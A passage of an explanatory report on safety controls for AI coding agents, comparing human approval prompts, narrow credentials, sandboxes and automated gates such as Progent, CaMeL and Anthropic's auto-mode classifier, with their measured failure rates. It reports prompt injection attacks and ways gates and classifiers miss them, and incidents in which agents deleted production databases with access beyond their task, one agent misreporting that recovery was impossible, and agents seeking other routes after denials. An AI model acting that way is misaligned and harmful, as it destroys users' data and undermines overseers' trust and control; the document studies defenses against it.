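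Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would predict this decline, but it may also reflect who was still answering prompts, since testers who click quickly could have reached their fiftieth prompt more often. Habituation within the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command.

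### What developers do with prompts at work

Records from real use are consistent with this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they are evidently willing to refuse something they have read and disagree with. Plans are also easier to judge than commands and appear less often. But plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention alone.

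Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed general programming languages, which is nearly as permissive because a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users bypassed the prompts because they kept interrupting the work, which is much the same reason machine operators disable guards.

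Even careful developers approve some actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than developers who didn't know of any. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts, so this doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. But it is a reason to doubt that training would make people review prompts more closely.

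Sometimes a prompt doesn't give even a careful reader enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. These reports provide little evidence of how often prompts succeed, because people rarely report harm that was avoided.

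*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge whether it is dangerous. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent copied customers' bank details into it ten steps earlier. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for another way to finish the task after a user denies permission, so the user may have to recognize the same danger again in a different command.

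### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, chance could move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. A larger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do at work. They may have been less careful because they had no files of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so an outsider can't judge how hard they were to spot.

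Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let Claude work for longer without interruption. In an earlier, more reserved article, it conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression". Even so, developers at work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated check.

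An independent experiment gives a better picture of human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as payments and emails. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance for which actions the agent could take, which it had to ask about first and which it could never take.

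Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, the automated reviewer about 54% and people with their own rules about 40%. Approving each action did at least as well as the automated review. But 39% of the actions in this experiment should have been blocked, and participants had just practiced judging examples, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. The low-prevalence effect would predict a large difference between the two experiments, although the tasks, people and reviewers also differed.

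Yan's study also gives a reason not to simply reduce the number of prompts. Participants with their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved more of the overreaching actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person had clicked to approve 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

### The expected number of dangerous approvals

The formula for machine protections, demands per year times the probability of failure on demand, also applies to prompts. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day for 200 days a year, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 20,000 prompts a year, 20 of them for dangerous requests. The prompt count and the dangerous share are invented, but the comparison between rows does not depend on them.

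| Protection | Dangerous requests that get through | Number per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 |
| Prompts, at the rate after 50 or more | 95% | 19 |
| Prompts at the average rate, but switched off for a quarter of the work | 90% | 18 |
| Prompts at the testers' average rate | 86% | 17.3 |
| Prompts, at the rate early in a session | 83% | 16.6 |
| Automated check, at the rate in the study | 11% | 2.2 |
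| A person responding to an alarm, by engineers' convention | 10% | 2 |

At the average rate, the developer answers 20,000 prompts to prevent fewer than three dangerous actions. At five seconds per answer, that is about ten hours of work for each action prevented. The engineers' convention for alarms would greatly overrate these prompts, since most of them appear when nothing is wrong.

A developer who refuses 3% of prompts, as users of Claude Code do, would refuse 600 a year. Nearly all of these refusals must be for reasons other than danger, such as a harmless command that the developer didn't want. Prompts may therefore be more useful for steering an agent than for preventing accidents.

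### Whether prompts are the weakest control

A prompt is better than no control if everything else stays the same, since even the testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. But it can be worse than no control if it replaces a stronger one, because a company that has an approval button may feel less need to restrict what the agent can access. A prompt can also shift blame to the user, as a product warning can, and more strongly because the user has to click Yes.

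Unlike a sign, a prompt appears at the moment of the action and requires an answer, so a prompt reserved for dangerous actions should work better than a sign. But an agent's prompts may appear before harmless commands all day, while a sign on a cabinet of acids hangs only where there is acid. A prompt that appears before every command may well work worse than a sign, because people learn that the message means nothing.

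A written rule, such as "never run the agent on the live database", doesn't interrupt anyone, but people have to remember it. A rule addressed to the agent is weaker than a prompt that software enforces. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and carried on when told to stop. A program that held each deletion for approval would at least have given the researcher a chance to refuse.

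Confirmation prompts rank with warnings in the hierarchy, though they are not always the weakest warnings. Firefox users heeded 93% of warnings about harmful software, while Anthropic's testers stopped 5% of dangerous commands late in a session. Routine approval of every command provides almost no control.

Confirmation prompts work better when they are rare and usually warranted, when the message describes the consequence and not just the command, and when the decision depends on something only the user knows, such as whether an email should go to a client today or whether a plan solves the right problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, so that a deletion with a backup looks different from one without.

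Making prompts rarer means letting some actions run without them. Suppose a filter in the example above sends the developer 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the safe ones. The developer would see about 218 prompts a year, roughly one per working day, and 18 of them, or one in 12, would be for dangerous requests. Two dangerous requests would run without a prompt. The filter would still prevent more harm than a prompt for every action, as long as the developer refused more than about 15% of the 18 dangerous requests they saw. The testers refused a slightly higher share early in a session.

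## Limiting what an automated agent is able to do

An agent with a confirmation prompt can still do damage if a person approves a harmful action. Controls higher in the hierarchy remove or block the agent's ability to do that damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access.

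Suppose a company tells an agent to remove old records from its test database, which developers fill with invented customer records to try out new software. The agent connects with a credential, a secret string that identifies it to the database. The same credential also lets it delete the production database, which holds real customers' records. The agent doesn't need that access for its task, so by Wayne's test the hazard is inessential.

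### One task at every level

| Measure | What it makes impossible | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: give the agent no delete function | Any deletion by the agent | Whoever clears the records instead may make a mistake | Finding another way to clear them |
| Substitution: connect the agent to a copy or a read-only replica | Loss of the original data | The agent may list the wrong records for deletion | Running the copy; someone else has to finish the job |
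| Engineering control: limit the credential to the test database | Deleting production data with that credential | The agent may delete the wrong test records or find another credential | Setting up and maintaining permissions |
| Engineering control: run the agent in a sandbox | Reaching files and addresses outside the permitted ones | The agent may damage anything it can still reach | Some tools don't work inside |
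| Administrative control: tell the agent to leave production alone | Nothing | The agent may delete production data anyway | A minute of typing |
| Warning: ask a person to approve each deletion | Nothing, once the person clicks Yes | The person may approve without reading | Constant interruptions |

An agent needs no delete function for clearing old test records if a nightly script rebuilds the test database from scratch. The rebuild removes those records without anyone choosing what to delete. The script could still destroy test data at a bad time, but it runs the same fixed commands every night.

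A read-only replica is a copy that the database keeps up to date but users cannot change. An agent connected to a replica can find the old records, but somebody else has to remove them. Other substitutions allow the deletion but keep it reversible, either by adding it as a new entry in append-only records or by delaying the removal of the data.

Wayne argues that barriers like these are easier to add in software than in a factory. A hydraulic press can crush a hand unless somebody adds a guard, whereas a program can do only what developers have given it the ability to do. One of Wayne's former employers had a rule to release new versions only at quiet times. The team turned this administrative control into an engineering control by adding a line to the release script that blocked releases during busy hours, unless someone used an override. Similarly, a company can withhold production login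 credentials from junior developers instead of just forbidding them to log in.

A barrier can be inconvenient even if it is cheap to build. Strict access rules could slow down a developer fixing an outage, as Wayne points out. Separate systems also cost money. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had two websites share one setup, against the advice of the coding agent Claude Code, because separate ones didn't seem worth the expense and trouble. The agent later destroyed the live network, services and database, including years of course records. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish real systems from what it could safely delete. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes restoring the data and says he now pays 10% more for hosting.

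### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. For the test records, it could work like this:

1. An administrator creates a database role that can read and delete records in the test database and do nothing else.
2. When the agent starts the task, a separate service gives it a token for that role. The token expires after an hour.
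3. The agent attaches the token to each request.
4. The database checks that the token is still valid and that the role allows the request. If the agent asks to delete production data, the database refuses.

The database rejects the request whether the agent misunderstood the task, confused the two databases or followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page. This meets Hallowell's condition that a control should still work when the worker makes a mistake.

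A credential can be limited in the data it covers, the operations it allows and how long it lasts. Expiry mainly protects against forgotten tokens. A permanent token always works, but if the agent does its cleanup for one hour a week and gets a new one-hour token each time, those tokens work for only 52 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.6% of the time. Expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing a valid token, since a deletion can take seconds.

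An agent doesn't have to hold the powerful credential that its work requires. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the online version of Claude Code handles access to GitHub, a service where developers store code. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a go-between program outside its sandbox. The proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only the branch of the code assigned to it, then attaches the real credential and passes the request on. The real credential never enters the sandbox, so a program running there can't steal or misuse it.

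Issuing a narrow credential does little good if the broad one stays on the computer. Hospitals had a similar problem when they introduced safer needles but left the old ones in the drawer.

### Sandboxes

A credential controls what the agent can do within a service, while a sandbox controls which files and services the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which limits access to both files and the network. The operating system enforces the file limits. By default, a command can read most of the computer but can change files only in the project folder. A proxy allows network connections only to approved addresses. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts, so the agent can't avoid them by putting a forbidden command inside a script.

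A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. Without network limits, a command could read a secret key and send it to a stranger's server. Without file limits, a command could tamper with a system file so that a program outside the sandbox makes the connection.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because most commands could run inside the sandbox without approval. This figure doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented. The reduction still matters for safety, because prompts are rarer and should mostly concern requests to go beyond the sandbox.

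But the sandbox may not protect the company's production data. Its proxy normally allows or blocks requests by server name and does not inspect encrypted traffic. If the test and production databases share a server, the proxy can't distinguish a request to delete a test record from one to delete a customer's record. The limited credential permits only the first, so the two controls complement each other.

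Stronger isolation encloses more of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, but not its file-editing tools or its connectors to outside services. A container encloses the whole program, and a virtual machine adds its own operating-system kernel, the core that controls access to the hardware. Anthropic rates the virtual machine as the strongest separation, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, was at first unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside the virtual machine. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside it.

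### Why an instruction is an administrative control

An instruction such as "never touch the production database" is part of the model's input text, along with the task, the files it has read and the results of earlier commands. All of this text influences the model's next command, but no other program checks that command against the instruction. The instruction can therefore make a forbidden action less likely, as training does with a worker, but it can't make it impossible.

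Anthropic makes the same distinction between what an agent tends to do, which instructions and model training influence, and what it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) likewise treats instructions as a description of intended behavior and relies on access controls to limit unauthorized actions and contain the damage. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organization, say in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* that "the model is never the control."

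Instructions to an agent have one advantage over training for people, because software can insert the same text at the start of every session so that no agent starts work without it. But the agent still has to recognize when an instruction applies and then follow it.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the project was under a "code and action freeze". The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to change the database. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data by hand.

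Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones "to prevent this categorically". Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat, which would replace a request not to change anything with a technical limit.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current design, in which the agent can change the development database but can only read production data, through a replica. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a developer publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. If the agent has removed a column from a table, publishing could also remove that column's real data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the developer's approval,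 so the protection here is again a confirmation prompt, though a rare one that describes a specific loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

A better-documented deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage their bookings. An agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor was working in staging, a test environment that imitates production. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

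1. The agent came across a credential that didn't match and tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
2. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token gave access to the whole account at Railway, the hosting company. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the production volume and the backups attached to it.

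The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental businesses no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

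The agent's written rules prohibited guessing, and they prohibited running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the second rule didn't strictly cover deleting a volume. Listing every destructive command in advance is hard.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since Replit's agent had been wrong about its own accident. But if the explanation is right, a rule against touching production would not have helped either, because the agent would have treated the deletion as allowed.

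Wayne made a similar mistake by typing into the wrong window. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, confused a production environment with a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. A rule about production works only if whoever follows it knows which system is production, but a limited credential restricts what they can do even if they don't know.

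The PocketOS case is detailed enough to compare the controls.

| Control | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| Written rules | No, the agent already had them |
| A token that could only change domains | Yes |
| A token that expired soon after the domain work | Yes, if it had expired before the agent found it |
| A sandbox with Claude Code's default settings | Doubtful, because commands can read most files and Railway's address might have been on the approved list |
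| A confirmation prompt | Only if the person had refused |
| Backups that the token could not reach | No, but recovery would have been quicker |

The last row matches the advice from the specialists at Amazon and SANS to keep backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both may be partly right. A project token would have protected the company's other projects, but if the domain work concerned the production project, the token might still have been able to delete that project's database. Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that allows domain changes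 and forbids deletion.

Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions like this one because an "overeager agent" should not be able to wipe out data with one request (Railway, 2026). The delay confused one customer, meirelon, who saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

### How access limits fail

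The most common weakness in these cases is broader access than anyone intended. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon says the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and blames a misconfigured role, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

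A narrower role should have prevented the outage whichever side is right, so the disagreement hardly matters for choosing a control. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards. The one it names, mandatory peer review for production access, is an administrative control.

Permissions also tend to widen over time. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox needs a new address, the user can allow it once or permanently. Projects and users can add folders that the agent may change, and some tools have to run outside the sandbox. Each exception may be reasonable, but exceptions accumulate unless somebody removes those no longer needed. Older systems also need checking. Replit announced separate development and production databases in July 2025, but its documentation still explains how to recognize an older app that uses one database for both.

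Some machines are designed to stop when a safety barrier fails. A lathe, for example, stops if a wire in its door switch is cut. By default, Claude Code keeps running if its sandbox can't start, displaying a warning and running commands without the sandbox. An administrator can change this setting so that the commands don't run at all. When the sandbox is working and blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox. That request normally goes to the user as a prompt, so the protection then depends on the user's answer. Administrators can also disable the option to run commands outside the sandbox.

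Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which can enclose the whole agent, is closer to fail-safe. If its settings file is missing, it starts with network access blocked, and if the file is invalid, it does not start. Anthropic warns users that a start without errors does not prove their settings loaded.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had given some security tests internet access they should not have had. It said it believed the resulting incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

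A configuration error persists from one demand to the next, unlike the random failures of a valve or a switch. Suppose 50 companies each have an agent that tries to delete production data once a year, and one of the companies has given its agent too broad a credential. On average the barrier fails in 2% of cases, a fifth of the rate engineers assume for a person responding to an alarm. But the company with the broad credential loses its data at the first attempt, while the other 49 lose nothing. A company that doesn't know whether its own credential is too broad therefore can't rely on the average.

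A company can easily test a limit by putting a dummy record in the production database and having a script try to delete it with the agent's credential. If the database rejects the deletion, the limit works for that operation. The script can run every night, far more often than a crew tests a shutoff valve. A similar script can check whether a sandbox blocks an address the agent shouldn't reach. These tests cover only the routes that somebody thought to include. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a token that its owners didn't know was dangerous.

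An agent with the correct credential can still make mistakes. The role for the test database allows it to delete any test record, including those that aren't old enough to delete. The company could limit the role further, for example to records more than 90 days old, but this works only if age determines whether a record is safe to delete. If a developer still needs an old record, the role would allow the agent to delete it anyway. To guard against that mistake, the company needs a rule or classifier that examines the particular action, or a backup from which someone can restore the record.

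## Checking an agent's action before it runs

To catch the mistakes that a limited credential still allows, a company can put a gate between the agent and the database. The gate is a program that works like the interlock on a lathe door:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as deleting a particular test record.
2. The gate holds the call and checks a condition, for instance that the record is more than 90 days old and that no developer has marked it as in use.
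3. If the condition holds, the gate passes the call to the database.
4. If it doesn't, the gate refuses and gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for another way to do the task.

Unlike a confirmation prompt, the gate works without anyone clicking. Its protection depends on how hard it is to bypass and how well its condition separates harmful actions from useful ones.

### Three requirements for a gate

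Computer scientists call a gate of this kind a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, sets three requirements:

- **Always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security system and have to be just as trustworthy.
- **Tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the gate can switch it off.
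- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyze and test the whole gate, or they can't know that it works.

Anderson describes a Honeywell computer that failed all three requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was off while most of the operating system ran, even when the system was doing a user's work. The operating system could not do the checking either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

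Coding agents have similar gaps. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of the three requirements. They also tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that access checks sat inside individual tools. When the file-editing tool blocked a change to a file, the agent could still make it with a typed command, just as a worker could reach into a lathe through the back door if only the front door had an interlock.

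### Why the gate must look at the system itself

The command "git reset --hard" restores a project's files to the last version the developer committed (recorded in git) and discards any later changes. This is harmless if there are none, but otherwise it can destroy a day's work. A check that receives only the command can't determine whether there are changes to lose. Anthropic therefore gives the automated check in Claude Code the output of "git status", which lists uncommitted changes, before the check evaluates such a command.

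The list has to come from git, not from the agent. An agent that wrongly believes it has committed everything will describe the command as safe, and a gate that relied on that description would repeat the mistake. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. A gate that looked up which environment used the volume could have found that production did. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same principle to leaks of private data. Its gate relies on stored records of where data came from and where it may go, and ignores any claim of permission in the agent's text.

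A gate can also calculate what state an action would leave the system in and block the action if that state would break a rule, as *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes. For the test database, the rule might require that at least half of the records remain.

The state can still change after the check. A developer might save a file after the gate finds no changes but before the reset runs, and the reset would then discard the new work. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) addresses this by joining the check and the action so that nothing can happen between them. With git, a simpler precaution is to copy the files before the reset so that the developer can restore them.

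### Progent: rules about tool calls

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a gate that checks each call's tool name and details against fixed rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule might allow messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, only if they go to Alice. The gate is mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read.

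In one example, Alice asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that she has emailed to herself:

1. A language model reads Alice's request and writes the first rules, which allow only a search for that email.
2. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to Alice's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that compares the old and new rules by exact logic, finds that the new ones allow more. They need approval.
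4. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. The solver finds that this allows less, so the change takes effect automatically.
5. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the gate blocks the attempt.

The hidden instruction might also mislead the model into proposing a rule that allows the email. But the solver would find that this rule allows more than the existing rules do, and hold it for approval. A language model can therefore write the rules, but it can't loosen them without approval.

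Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, software approved every request for looser rules, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

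Progent can't stop harm that the task's permissions allow. If the agent may book any hotel, an attacker can try to steer it toward a particular one. The Progent paper leaves two such attacks out of its AgentDojo tests, arguing that even a person could not have recognized them.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design, prevents untrusted text from adding any action to an agent's plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague.

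- A planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the result to the colleague.
- A separate model reads the notes and writes the summary. This model has no access to tools.
- Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who may not read it.

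A hidden instruction in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient to the program. Tracking the data also helps with harm that builds up over several steps. Customers' bank details keep their label when the agent copies them into a spreadsheet, so the software can refuse to email the spreadsheet to a supplier. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists other gates that check a call against earlier ones, though they can consider only the calls they observe.

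The disadvantage is that the planning model must write the program without reading the data. Alice's request to carry out an emailed to-do list is hard for CaMeL because the steps are in the email, and CaMeL is designed to keep an email from adding steps. Progent can request looser rules once the agent has read the list.

### How much useful work the rules cost

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested both designs and their own newer gate on AgentDojo. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model.

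| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |

Without a gate, the agent completed 68 of the 97 ordinary tasks. With Progent, it completed 59. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 29 tasks with it, less than half as many as without a gate. The comparison may favor SecureClaw, since its developers ran the tests and had to adapt the other two systems.

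Other figures for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) puts its completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports 37.5% on the banking tasks with CaMeL's security policies on, about half the rate without them. The choice of model probably explains some of the variation. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance penalty from their own extension of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable.

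The loss may be larger outside these tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defenses on more open-ended tasks that require the agent to adapt as it goes. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defense that was run on it than with no defense, although most of those defenses had done reasonably well on AgentDojo.

Several designs from 2026 repair particular weaknesses:

- **SecureClaw** ties each approval to one exact request. If the gate approves sending an invoice to one address and the agent then changes the address, a separate program refuses to send it. This program is the only one that can send email. It blocked all 25 attempts to cheat it and allowed all 4 legitimate requests.
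- **Multi-CaMeL**, by Peters-Gill and colleagues, protects teams of agents. In their demonstration, one agent passed on text from a database of job applicants, and the next agent treated an instruction hidden in it as a request from the user. It emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, although every agent was using CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels.
- **Randori**, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded.
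- **Agenra** comes closest to meeting the requirement that people can verify the gate. According to *Agenra* (2026), a computer has checked proofs about the functions at its core.

Even a proven gate enforces only the rules written for it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that looked for a call's destination in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". The email tool's fields were called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate did not recognize them. Similarly, the four attacks that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo were actions that its rules permitted, such as one aimed at the wrong target.

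### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Fixed rules work best when each tool has a narrow purpose. A programming agent can run almost any command, and a rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files won't stop a script that deletes them another way. The automated check in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, therefore uses a language model as a classifier to assess what a command would do, taking into account the contents of any script the agent has just written.

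Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, because this changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder, where developers can review the changes through version control. Most other actions, including typed commands and web requests, go through up to two stages:

1. The model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
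2. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and can allow it.

The model applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, turning off logs and skipping reviews. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorize deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

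### Why the classifier does not see the agent's reasoning

The classifier's input is mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to allow something dangerous, for instance if the agent wrote that the user had already approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of a web page, because attackers can hide instructions there. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

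Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overreaching actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

A drawback of the restriction is that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. The output of "git status" avoids this trade-off because it comes from the system rather than from the agent's account of the system's state.

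### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' work | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The developer in the earlier example makes 20,000 requests a year, 20 of them dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 1,700 harmless actions a year and miss one or two dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 80 harmless actions and miss three or four dangerous ones.

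The 17% is uncertain because it represents only 9 of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions also came from Anthropic employees' own sessions, and other companies' agents may overreach in different ways.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

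Anthropic later gave the classifier more information, such as whether code was going to a public or private destination. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier then missed 7% of artificial attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to guide the changes, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set Anthropic had never seen.

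The company Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection attacks on three Claude models. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with no permission checks, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Because so few attacks succeeded without checks, the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

### Hard denials and repeated blocks

Because the classifier often misjudges whether a user has consented, Anthropic has made some actions hard denials, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier should never approve these, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to take such an action must turn off auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions. But enforcing a hard denial on leaks still requires the classifier to recognize that a command would leak data, while a sandbox can block the outside address without that judgment.

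When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. Each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a dangerous action will get at least one through 43% of the time. With ten versions, this rises to 84%.

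Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the program shuts down. At an error rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 needless blocks. Ordinary work should seldom reach these limits, so a user who gets such a request has good reason to read it.

### Where the classifier ranks

The classifier is an engineering control in the sense that it works without anyone having to make a decision each time. It protects a developer who is away from the keyboard, and its performance doesn't decline after fifty commands, as the testers' did. Among sessions flagged for review by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is only modest support, because users chose their own mode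 and another model graded the harm.

However, the classifier is much less reliable than most engineering controls. It missed 17% of the real overreaching actions and 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers, so it falls short of even the lowest safety integrity level.

A reference monitor must be completely verifiable, and no one can completely verify a large language model. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier doesn't fully isolate it, because the agent also wrote the commands that the classifier reads. Li and colleagues point to this weakness in model-based permission monitors.

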